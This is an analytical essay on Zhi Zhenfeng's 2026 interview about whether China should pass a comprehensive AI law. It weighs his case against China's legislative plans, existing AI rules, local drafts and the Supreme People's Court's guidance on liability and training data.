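# Zhi Zhenfeng on whether China should pass a comprehensive artificial intelligence law

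## China's planned AI law and the rules already in force

Zhi Zhenfeng is a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, and chief editor of its Blue Book on the rule of law in cyberspace. Zhi thinks China should pass a unified law on artificial intelligence, but only once it has made rules for particular fields of AI and conditions are suitable.

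A unified, or comprehensive, AI law is a single national statute that sets general rules for AI across all sectors. China does not have one. Zhi discussed whether it should in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Put encouraging innovation and supporting development in a prominent place"), an interview published in Legal Daily on 3 July 2026. The reporter, Chen Lei, also interviewed Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, whose answers appear separately. Legal Daily notes that Zhi receives a special State Council allowance for experts. This is a scholar's credential, and the headline presents both interviewees as experts offering suggestions, so Zhi's answer does not commit anyone in government. Zhi also described "fields first, general law later" as the path China is already on. The answer is therefore partly advice and partly a claim about official policy, which can be compared with the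 government's own plans.

### The ranks of law and what a legislative plan means

National law in China has three main ranks below the constitution. The highest is statutes, some of which the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, passes at its yearly session. Its Standing Committee passes most of the rest. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank second, and departmental rules, issued by ministries and regulators, rank third. Lower ranks have to fit the higher ones, and in the circular on its 2025 work plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the State Council ordered a faster clean-up of regulations and rules that conflict with higher law. A unified AI law would be a statute, while nearly all of China's AI-specific rules today are departmental rules.

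The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative work plan that sorts projects by tier. The State Council's plan covers the bills it means to send to the legislature and the regulations it means to issue itself, while the Standing Committee's covers the bills it expects to review. The Standing Committee's plan for this year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI is listed below these, among the "preparatory" projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft and which the Committee will review "as circumstances allow".

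NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature, calls these backup projects. It says most of them will probably become law eventually but are unlikely to come up for review in the year of the plan. In the 2024 plan, AI ranked just below this level. The Committee listed 23 backup projects by title, then added a few subjects for research, including AI, without naming a bill for them.

A law's place in the annual legislative plans is evidence that officials are working on it, but its tier is a poor guide to when they will finish. A telecommunications law was a preparatory project in the State Council's plan for 2023 and in the Standing Committee's plans for 2024, 2025 and 2026. An amendment to the law on tendering and bidding has been one tier higher, among the bills due for a first review, in each of the last three years, apparently without getting one. Other projects have moved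 quickly, such as a law on Antarctic activities that was a preparatory project in the 2025 plan and a pending bill in the 2026 plan.

### The planned law from 2023 to 2025

The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June 2023. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), first lists 17 bills due for submission to the Standing Committee and names the body drafting each one. It then lists 34 bills that the State Council was only preparing to submit. The "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" is 25th on this second list, and the annex names no drafting body for it.

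Two days later, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the Standing Committee in 2023. This was a misreading, which the law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) repeated for the following year. The State Council's second plan, released on 9 May 2024, again listed the draft AI law as a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Standing Committee's plans for 2025 and 2026 include no AI bill among the pending bills, so none had reached the Committee by then. The full Congress passed another project from the same 2023 list, the National Development Planning Law, in March 2026.

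The legislature's own wording was different from the start. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024) mentions AI only in a phrase about "legislative projects" on cyber governance and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and does not name an AI Law.

That July, Wang Hongyu explained the legislature's thinking at a conference in Beijing. Wang directed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which does much of the legislature's drafting. According to Geopolitechs, Wang said lawmakers should first interpret existing law more broadly, for instance on the use of copyrighted works to train large models. For particular uses, such as connected vehicles, local governments or the State Council could receive authority to legislate. Urgent problems called for amendments or for "small, quick, agile" legislation (*xiao kuai ling*),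 meaning short rules passed quickly to address one concrete problem. General AI legislation would cover the questions common to the whole field. Zhi took a very similar position two years later, but Wang, unlike Zhi, spoke for the institution that would handle the bill. Geopolitechs concluded at the time that a law was at least two or three years away, and so far that has proved correct.

The State Council also changed its language in 2025. Its plan for that year has one sentence on the subject, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The annex no longer lists the draft AI Law, either among the 16 bills due for submission or among the 25 that the State Council was preparing to submit.

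Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview by practising lawyers, treats this as a pivot away from a standalone law and towards AI's healthy development within the existing legal order. That is partly right, since a named bill did drop off the list. But the Standing Committee had used the same new phrase a year earlier, and the State Council may just have adopted the legislature's wording. The State Council also told its departments to keep studying projects that were not on the 2025 plan, so the bill's absence does not show that anyone had given up on the law. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) kept the phrase about AI and changed only the one next to it, from "cyber governance" to dealing with illegal acts online.

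### The official statements of 2026

The first signals of 2026 came in March, when the Standing Committee pledged in its annual work report to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Three days after that report appeared, Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate such research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The promise carries some weight because the Justice Ministry coordinates the government's lawmaking and drafts many of its bills.

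The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans for 2026 on 11 May, but the plans differ in tone. The State Council undertook to "improve AI governance" and to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". In the interview, Zhi also cited a commitment in the same plan to speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee's entry on AI is familiar from earlier plans, though it now appears next to online abuse. It uses neither "comprehensive" nor "accelerate", but the committee does ask the responsible bodies to get on with research and drafting.

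At a press conference later in May, the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, promised to speed up "research on and advancement of" comprehensive AI legislation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Wu also praised small, quick, agile lawmaking as a way to respond fast, and cited recent regulations on subjects such as supplies for cruise ships. So the ministry responsible does not treat a preference for small rules as a reason to stop work on a general law.

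The remaining statements come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, held a press conference on 31 July, which ITHome covered under the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), or "NDRC: will speed up the legislative process for the AI Law". The article reports Jiang's remarks on risk monitoring, early warning and the effects of AI on jobs, but none about a law. The headline may reflect something Jiang said at the event, but on its own it is weak evidence for the return of a titled AI Law.

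The statement of 3 November is firmer. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised to take stock of China's experience in governing AI and to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, which would provide the main framework for a system of AI laws and regulations. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's report of the event, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), notes that China still has no unified national legislation specifically on AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey by practising lawyers, points out that the government has not published an official draft either. The drafts in circulation are academic proposals without legal force. They include the Model AI Law, from a research group at Zhi's academy, and a rival Scholars' Draft.

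These statements only partly fit Zhi's account. Zhi describes rules for separate fields now and the general law afterwards, but the State Council and the NDRC have promised in these statements to accelerate both.

### Comprehensive legislation, an AI Law and a code

Much of the confusion about timing comes from translation. When the 2026 plans appeared, Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post reported in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future* that China had confirmed for the first time that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law". The State Council's term was *zonghexing lifa*, "comprehensive legislation". *Lifa* can mean lawmaking or what it produces, and Chinese nouns do not show whether there is one product or several. The term also does not specify legal rank. In its 2025 plan, the State Council counted 30 of its own regulations as legislative projects,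 along with 16 bills meant for the legislature. Comprehensive AI legislation could therefore be a statute, a State Council regulation or a package.

A statute still seems the most likely result. The Standing Committee, which passes statutes, has AI on its own list, and Wang Ruomeng's word "basic" suggests something that other rules would rest on. But the title "Artificial Intelligence Law", which the State Council used in 2023 and 2024, does not appear in the AI passages of either 2026 plan or in the NDRC's November statement. And if "for the first time" means the first official sign of a general AI law, that sign came three years earlier, in the plan of June 2023.

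A code differs from a comprehensive law because it consolidates existing statutes. China adopted an Ecological and Environmental Code in March 2026, and the Standing Committee describes that work as integrating, compiling and revising existing environmental law. China has hardly any AI statutes to consolidate, and the official plans list AI legislation among projects for research and drafting and do not mention compiling a code.

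Zhi calls the eventual statute a "unified AI law". Zhi quotes the State Council's promise of comprehensive legislation as the latest news, but does not say whether it refers to the same law. If it does, the government may be closer to judging conditions ripe than the phrase "when conditions are ripe" suggests.

### The rules already in force

China already regulates AI companies without a dedicated AI law. Zhi's list of existing laws starts with the Civil Code and the Criminal Law, which apply to AI as to everything else, followed by three statutes on digital matters: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Only the Cybersecurity Law has a provision specifically on AI. The legislature amended it in October 2025, adding what Chambers identifies as the first statutory provisions on the safe development of AI. The new Article 20 requires the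 state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. It sets no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500 observes, but it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

The detailed duties are in departmental rules, most of them written by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The table draws on Legal 500, and on Chambers for facial recognition.

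| Subject | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the regulator and undergo security assessments; users may opt out of personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis (artificial or altered text, images, audio and video) | 2023 | Providers must verify users' real names, manage content and label synthetic material |
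| Generative AI services for the public | 2023 | Providers must use lawful training data, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output and handle complaints; research that the public cannot access is exempt |
| Facial recognition | 2025 | Organisations that store facial data on more than 100,000 people must register with the local internet regulator |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Providers must add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms must check for them |
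| Ethics review | March 2026 | Organisations must set up internal ethics committees; some high-risk work also needs outside experts |
| AI companions and similar services | July 2026 | Providers must disclose that the user is dealing with an AI and guard against emotional dependency |

Zhi singles out the first three as departmental rules that dealt promptly with new problems. They also build on one another. The 2022 rules created algorithm filing, which requires certain services to register their algorithms. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of the same kind of service to follow that procedure, so the regulator did not have to design a new one when chatbots arrived.

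The Cyberspace Administration is already enforcing these rules without needing an AI law. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped the filing procedure, lacked adequate security review or left generated content unlabeled, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints.

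## Why Zhi would make small rules first and a general law later

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi begins by saying that lawmakers dealing with a frontier technology have to judge when to act, how far to go and what effect the law will have. China has so far made the most urgent rules first, passed others as they matured and revised them along the way.

Zhi gives three reasons for making small rules first and a unified law later. First, small, quick, agile rules have provided a lot of experience and dealt effectively with real problems in the industry. Second, AI's uses differ so much that rules for separate fields can be more precise, while a general law covering everything might contain only empty principles. Third, court cases, local laws and experimental legislation can provide experience for a later national law.

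Zhi's sequence depends mostly on the last of these reasons, how much lawmakers can learn by waiting, because only that one explains why a general law should come later. If small rules work, China has a reason to keep making them, but not necessarily to add a general law eventually. The variety of AI's uses, on its own, would count against ever passing a long general law, since hospitals and delivery platforms will probably have as little in common in ten years as they do now.

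China Daily's English version of the interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), combines Zhi's answers with Dai Xin's without marking who said what. Dai made the opening point about governance tools that China developed for social media, online games and e-commerce, as well as the later points about an "agenda framework" and balancing stability with flexibility. The English version also omits Zhi's three conditions for a general law, which are in the Chinese text. The evidence for Zhi's view is this one interview, and it does not show whether Zhi thought the same in 2023, when the State Council first listed a draft AI Law.

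### Whether small rules have worked

Zhi credits China's approach with solving problems in algorithm governance, generative AI risks and the misuse of facial recognition, but gives no figures on compliance or harm, so this is an expert's judgement, not a finding. The claim about speed is easy to accept because rules on generative AI were in force in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Effectiveness is harder to judge, and this year's enforcement campaign suggests that some companies were still ignoring the requirement to file their algorithms four years after it became mandatory.

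Some legal scholars are less satisfied. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that China's scattered AI rules lack a central purpose, so they leave gaps and regulate some things twice. Wang works at the same institute as Zhi but wants a dedicated AI law. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that disputes over the legal nature of algorithm filing have hampered it in practice and that its scope is unclear. These are also judgements rather than measurements, but Liu is criticising one of the rules that Zhi counts as a success.

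Zhi's own list of gaps also weakens the claim. Zhi thinks China still lacks key rules on data circulation, intellectual property and who is liable along the chain from developer to user. The small rules seem to have worked best where a regulator can order an identifiable company to, for example, register an algorithm or label a video. They have done much less to settle obligations between private parties.

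### Whether a general law would be empty

Zhi's premise that AI's uses differ widely is sound, and others share it. An essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as uniform and overlooking differences in how far the technology has developed, what systems can do and where people use them. But the essay is about how to design AI legislation, and these differences do not imply that China should wait.

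A general law also does not have to cover every use in detail. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) proposes a general part for rules that apply everywhere and special parts for particular matters. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang Linghan, 2024) recommends a law in the style of general provisions, which lawmakers would fill out step by step. Either design would leave the precise rules in separate fields, as Zhi wants.

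Zhi praises the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law as a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI, though the article sets no detailed duties for companies. If that article is useful because other rules can be based on it, a short general law could be useful for the same reason, even if Zhi might call its provisions "empty principles."

The local drafts of 2026 also offer some evidence that the common part of such a law would contain definite duties. They share requirements for safety assessment of models, ethics review, algorithm filing, labels on generated content and stricter supervision of riskier uses, all of which apply across many industries. The variety of AI's uses is therefore a good reason to keep a general law short but a weak reason to postpone it.

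### What local laws and courts can teach

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022. The newsweekly Liaowang (瞭望), in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), described a second, larger wave this October. Drafts from Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached a first review, Guangzhou's was about to go to its third, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had put theirs out for public comment.

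Shenzhen offers a small example of the learning Zhi has in mind. Its law made the city government responsible for publishing lists of situations where AI could be used. When the city's legislature checked how the law was working, it found some tendency to publish the lists but neglect the applications themselves. It recommended improvements, which the city adopted in later policies.

The new drafts also propose answers to questions that national rules have not yet covered in detail. Jiangsu's draft would let people ask for an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect their interests in fields such as health care, finance and justice. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are still uncertain.

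This experience has limits, though. The laws in the new wave were still drafts in mid-October, so they had produced no results. Shenzhen's lesson was about promoting AI, not controlling its risks, and the new drafts are all likewise titled as laws to promote the industry. The drafts also resemble one another partly because they repeat the same national requirements, and to that extent they are not independent experiments.

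The more serious limit is that local laws cannot cover every subject. Experts and local lawmakers told Liaowang that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions still need national law. The legislature would learn little about these questions by waiting for more local laws.

Courts can help with liability, because they have to decide who pays even when no AI law exists. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls*, describes a Hangzhou worker who checked the accuracy of AI-generated answers for a financial technology firm. The worker refused a demotion and a pay cut, and the firm dismissed him after telling him AI could replace him. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against the firm, holding that replacing someone to save money was not a "material change in objective circumstances", which the law required for the dismissal. The court presented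 the judgment as a possible guide for later rulings.

This case fits Zhi's account. The judges decided it under existing law, and Hangzhou's draft AI law now has a provision against malicious layoffs in the name of AI. Liaowang does not connect the provision to the ruling, but a national legislature could learn from both.

But Zhang also reports that experts say the lack of a unified framework is hampering the legal system's efforts to deal with a surge in AI cases. The article's opening gives no number of cases, so the size of the surge is unclear. Legislators can learn from these lawsuits when they write a later law, but until then workers and companies have to go to court to find out what the rules are.

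### How to tell when conditions are ripe

Zhi says that before passing a general law, lawmakers need to understand how AI develops, know how industries use it, and have a firm grasp of existing rules and regulatory practice. Zhi sets no date or threshold for these conditions and does not say who should decide whether they have been met.

Knowledge of existing rules is the easiest to check, since the government could publish an inventory of them with an assessment of how each has worked. Part of this work is already compulsory, because a 2021 State Council notice, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施〈中华人民共和国行政处罚法〉的通知*, told its departments to evaluate the penalties in their rules in batches every five years. The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022, so their penalties should come up for evaluation by about 2027.

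Zhi says lawmakers need to know how AI is applied in order to decide what to regulate and how strictly. They arguably have that knowledge when they can write a list of uses, graded by risk, that regulators find workable. This condition seems partly met. Shenzhen and Shanghai already require assessment in advance for high-risk uses, and rely on disclosure and later control for the rest. But Dong Yulan, an official in Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told Liaowang that the current approach leaves room to refine the list of risks and the standards.

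The main difficulty is understanding how AI develops, because it changes so fast that one year's understanding may be out of date the next. A legislature that waited for the technology to settle might wait indefinitely. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University suggests that the broader implications of something new may take about ten years to become visible, and recommends moving fast in small steps. Ten years from ChatGPT's release would be late 2032.

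Liu Taizong, who heads economic crime prosecution at China's top prosecuting body, draws the opposite lesson from the same speed. He argued in November that rapid change requires updating the rules continuously. According to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), Liu also said prosecutors would work with lawmakers to advance legal frameworks "such as the AI law". On this view, fast change is a reason to write a law that is easy to revise.

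Rules can also outlast the technology that regulators had in mind when they wrote them. China's 2022 algorithm rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), define algorithmic recommendation to include "generative or synthetic" algorithms. Regulators wrote this definition before ChatGPT existed, without needing to foresee how language models would develop.

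Zhi could reasonably reply that mistakes in a statute do more harm than mistakes in a departmental rule. A general law applies to every sector, and the legislature can take years to amend one, as the stalled change to the law on tendering and bidding suggests. A ministry can correct its own rule much faster. If existing rules already handle the urgent dangers, waiting does little harm and avoids errors that would be hard to undo. This argument does not require anyone to understand AI completely. It is much weaker on liability, where existing rules leave a gap, and weaker against a short law of general provisions, which would contain fewer details to get wrong.

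The reply also suggests a more usable test than Zhi's. Lawmakers could ask whether a legal duty has stayed useful as the technology changed, rather than whether they understand the technology. Algorithm filing arguably passes this test, since regulators carried it over from recommendation feeds to generative AI. Filing is also one of the things Zhi would move into higher law.

### Raising algorithm filing to higher law

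Zhi wants China to raise its rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank at a suitable time, so that they carry more authority and are easier to enforce. Zhi's Chinese text calls the existing rules departmental rules, so a State Council regulation, which is one rank higher, would be enough to carry out the proposal. China Daily calls them "administrative regulations", the usual English name for State Council regulations, which would mean they already hold that rank.

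A rule's rank determines which punishments it can create. The limits below come from the Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* and, for the size of fines, from the State Council's 2021 notice. They apply where no higher law already covers the breach.

| Instrument | Penalties it may create |
|---|---|
| Departmental rule | Warnings, notices of criticism and fines of up to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 yuan for harmful breaches involving life, health or financial safety |
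| State Council regulation | Any penalty except restriction of personal freedom, so also larger fines, confiscation, suspension of business and loss of licences |
| Statute | Any penalty, including detention |

A department needs the State Council's approval to set a fine above its limit. Its fines also may not exceed those that statutes and State Council regulations set for similar breaches.

Under the 2022 rules, a company that launches a news feed that can sway public opinion must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch, including the algorithm's type and the company's own assessment of it. If the company doesn't file, the regulator issues a warning or a notice of criticism and sets a deadline to correct this. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator suspends the service's information updates and imposes a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

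The maximum fine is roughly US$14,000, which is trivial for a large platform. It is also the ordinary limit for a departmental rule. The Cyberspace Administration approved the algorithm rules on 16 November 2021, one day after the date of the State Council's notice, so it could not have set a much higher fine without special permission.

The same fine applies to a company that fails to tell users how its recommendations work. The algorithm rules set no fine of their own for skipping the required security assessment and refer regulators to other laws and rules. If a statute or State Council regulation already punishes a breach of the filing or transparency duties, its penalties apply instead, so the low maximum does not always protect companies.

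The power to suspend updates might also be more legally secure if a higher-level law granted it. A departmental rule may not create a penalty that restricts a company's business, and the State Council's notice forbids departments to introduce penalties under another name. Whether suspending updates is such a penalty is debatable.

A State Council regulation on algorithms could solve these problems without a vote in the legislature. It could set much larger fines, penalize a missed assessment directly and provide clearly for suspension. A special statute on algorithms could do the same and also add detention. It could give regulators every type of penalty that a general AI law could. Under the State Council's notice, a department should ask for a statute or a State Council regulation when a fine in one of its rules needs to continue and deserves a higher legal rank.

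A general law would be more useful for widening the duties. Filing applies only to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, so it would not normally reach a bank's credit-scoring model or a hospital's diagnostic system. If lawmakers wanted one scheme of filing, transparency and assessment across all sectors, with several regulators applying the same definitions, a general law would be the natural place for it. In either case, higher legal rank would not by itself resolve the problems that Liu Tianlong describes, because drafters would still have to decide what filing legally is and what it covers.

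This example supports Zhi's preference for special legislation, because China could soon make algorithm filing much easier to enforce without deciding whether to pass a general law.

### Zhi's advice and the government's "accelerate"

Zhi's advice is harder to reconcile with the government's promises this year to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. Zhi says lawmakers should for now fill the important gaps within the framework of existing special rules, and lists priorities for the next three to five years that do not include a general law. Although Zhi does not say so, a strict reading of this list would put the law off until about 2029 at the earliest. However, one of the priorities, dividing liability between developers, providers and users, could easily be a chapter of a general law.

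Zhi apparently sees no conflict and treats the State Council's promise as a sign that China is pursuing high-quality AI legislation. The two positions are compatible if "accelerate" refers to research and drafting, which can begin long before a law passes. The Standing Committee's plan supports this reading because it sets no date for a review. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* also quotes a senior legislative official who saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, but the report is undated and may predate this year's promises.

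Zhi, however, puts the special rules first, while Wang Ruomeng, in the NDRC's November statement, promised to speed up both kinds of legislation together and did not say that conditions had to be ripe first. If the general law arrives early, ministries may have to rewrite special rules they have only just made, while the drafters of a late one will have to fit it around whatever the ministries have put in place by then.

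The two positions now look more like stages of one process than rival plans, mainly because the government has not yet published a bill. That would change if the Standing Committee scheduled an AI bill for first review in 2027. Zhi would then have to argue either that conditions were ripe or that the government was moving too soon.

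## What "development and security" means in Zhi's proposals

"Development and security" is the standard official formula for Chinese AI policy, meaning that the state should promote growth and guard against risk together. Xu and Zhang point out that Article 3 of the 2023 measures on generative AI commits the state to giving the two equal weight and to combining innovation with governance by law. In September, the Supreme People's Court repeated that wording in the Opinion *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), its first general guidance to judges on AI disputes. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also gives the two equal weight.

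The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law follows the same idea, since it directs the state to build up training data and computing power as well as to strengthen security supervision. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated a commentary on the article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, who reads the law as treating AI neither as a mere danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, a law firm's overview, also describes the law as balancing development and security. But the article doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict, such as when more training data means less privacy.

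### Where Zhi puts the weight

Zhi speaks of a "dialectic" in which development and security form a unity. In the Marxist vocabulary of Chinese official writing, this means that the two are in tension but depend on each other. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), a symposium of eight scholars, opens with the same idea, which is not Zhi's own.

Zhi advises lawmakers to get the "timing, degree and effect" of a law right. Zhi does not define these words, but other answers in the Legal Daily interview suggest that timing means passing urgent rules first and others as they mature, and that degree means how strictly to regulate. Effect presumably means whether a rule solves the problem it was made for, since Zhi praises existing rules for doing so.

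Zhi wants new legislation to give a prominent place to encouraging innovation and supporting development, and to focus for now on removing institutional obstacles to AI's development. For security, Zhi relies mostly on what China already has. Regulators would make full use of existing law, safety assessments and filing to maintain a minimum level of safety, and special rules would address new problems as they appear.

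This division makes sense if existing law is adequate and regulators enforce it. Zhi believes that China has built an initial system of risk control covering the whole AI industry and every stage of its work. In the first stage of this year's campaign, the internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a July digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That shows active enforcement, but it also means that many products had reached users without complying.

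Zhi's emphasis on development also has limits. One of the four priorities for the next three to five years is to move filing and assessment rules into higher-level law, which would strengthen security.

### Data, liability and global governance

The first priority is to help data, algorithms and computing power move more freely. Zhi says much more about data than about the other two. Zhi wants rules on the lawful use of training data, who has property rights in data, how companies may trade it and how they share the income. Zhi considers this the area where rules are scarcest and their absence holds the industry back most.

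The CCID research institute's *AI领域数据合理使用的司法实践与产业启示* (2026) likewise calls unclear limits on the fair use of data a bottleneck for the industry. It also reports that courts have had trouble deciding who owns datasets that lack the originality copyright requires, because China has no clear legal basis for rights in them.

The Supreme People's Court has since filled part of this gap. In an Opinion published two months after Zhi's interview, the court told judges to protect developers' rights in data that they lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed, according to People's Daily Online's *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026). Datasets that qualify as compilations receive copyright protection. These protections help a company whose speech recordings appear on a competitor's website, but the Opinion does not create the rules on trading data and sharing income that Zhi also wants.

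Zhi's priority on liability is to clarify what developers, providers and users are each responsible for and to improve remedies for people who are harmed, but Zhi does not propose how to divide the responsibility. As a starting point for judges, the court has now said that whoever causes harm through AI is liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. People's Daily reports that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation by overburdening a young industry. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译：人工智能纠纷的司法适配逻辑*, explains that physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability instead, because they can injure people directly. For chatbots used in medicine or finance, the court kept the fault standard but expects more care from the provider.

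Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on another firm's model, and the chatbot's answers falsely describe a hotel owner as a convicted fraudster. Under the Opinion, the owner can notify the provider of the service, giving initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly stop the false answers, it is liable for the damage. The court's adjudication committee also left open the possibility of liability without notice where the infringement is obvious, according to the People's Court Daily article *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026).

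The model developer's duties are less clear. The travel company can block the answer, but probably only the developer can retrain the model, and it may never see the notice. Under the Opinion, judges are to consider how much control each party has and whether the model is general or specialised, open or closed. They therefore divide responsibility case by case, so Zhi's third priority is still unfinished.

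Zhi's last priority is for China to turn its Global AI Governance Initiative into practical measures and to support international exchange and cooperation on the condition that national security is protected. This is one place where Zhi ranks security above development. An early practical step came in the month of the interview, when Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Merits & Tree.

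### Sandboxes and tolerance for error

Zhi also asks for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, a phrase that has been in Chinese law since 2020. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, explains it as giving new kinds of business time to develop and room to make mistakes, while the government intervenes in proportion to the public risk. Liu supports the approach but warns that its flexibility can make regulation unpredictable.

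One tool for this is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules or penalties relaxed. The company learns what compliance will involve, and the regulator sees problems before the product reaches the wider market. Sandboxes began in financial technology, and Luo and Hong note in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* that Chinese research on them still mostly concerns that field. In *静态到敏捷*, Lü Yue, Chen Xu, Peng Zixuan and colleagues (2026) compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that their designs were still exploratory and that countries differed in their approaches to legal authorisation and limits.

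Zhi pairs sandboxes with mechanisms for tolerating and correcting errors. The courts already use similar language. In March, the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that judges had grasped the "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

Tolerating companies' errors is a problem when those errors harm other people. A company might reasonably escape a fine for an honest mistake during a supervised trial, but someone wrongly denied a loan in that trial would still want compensation. Zhi does not say whether tolerance would extend to such claims. Xu and Zhang also worry that companies, which know more than regulators about their own systems, could use a sandbox to bend the standards in their favour. They suggest having independent bodies audit the companies.

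### The risks Zhi names

Most of the dangers Zhi names are familiar from existing internet regulation. Zhi wants strict rules on how AI companies collect, use, store and transmit personal information, and a ban on obtaining it illegally or abusing it. Zhi also wants the law to prevent algorithmic discrimination and protect fair treatment in employment and services. Elsewhere in the interview, Zhi mentions the misuse of facial recognition and the risks of generative AI, but does not list those risks.

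Zhi does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, but this doesn't indicate Zhi's view, because the reporter asked about legislation and never raised the subject. The court's announcement of its Opinion does mention it, quoting Xi Jinping's statement at this year's World AI Conference that measures to prevent loss of control must improve promptly as the technology advances.

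### Training a model on forum posts and novels

The two aims conflict when a company wants to train a model on material that other people wrote. For example, a developer might copy millions of posts from public forums, including some in which people describe their illnesses under their own names, and thousands of novels that are free to read online. More data would probably improve the model, but the patients did not expect their posts to be used this way, and the novelists would receive nothing.

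If the developer had bought stolen medical records, the ban on illegally obtained personal information would apply under Zhi's principles, however useful the records were. For posts that anyone can read, Zhi's advice could support either allowing or restricting collection, because Zhi wants data to flow more freely but also wants strict rules on collecting it.

The court has given a more definite answer in Article 6 of the Opinion. Training on lawfully public personal information is generally acceptable within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused. Judges decide what is reasonable by considering whether the model needs the data, how sensitive the data is, and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. If the use has a major effect on someone's rights, the developer must get any consent the law requires.

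A post about repairing a phone could therefore usually be used for training, but using a post about cancer, written under a real name to ask other patients for advice, would be much more doubtful. The rule leans towards development because it leaves individuals to refuse, and people who do not know about the training cannot do so.

The novels are a harder case because the court's drafters could not agree on whether training on copyrighted works without permission is legal. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) describes the two sides. Supporters of free use compared training to human learning, which does not interfere with the normal use of a book, and argued that asking huge numbers of scattered authors for permission would be extremely expensive. Opponents replied that models can sometimes reproduce the works or generate competing ones, that commercial training may deserve different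 treatment, and that China's existing fair-use provisions do not cover training.

The court left the question open and plans to guide judges through reference cases until conditions are ripe for a rule. That sounds very much like Zhi's method. But Zhi recommends both making urgent rules first and making rules when they are mature, and here the two conflict. Zhi says China needs rules most urgently for training data, but the disagreement among the drafters suggests that the question is not yet mature.

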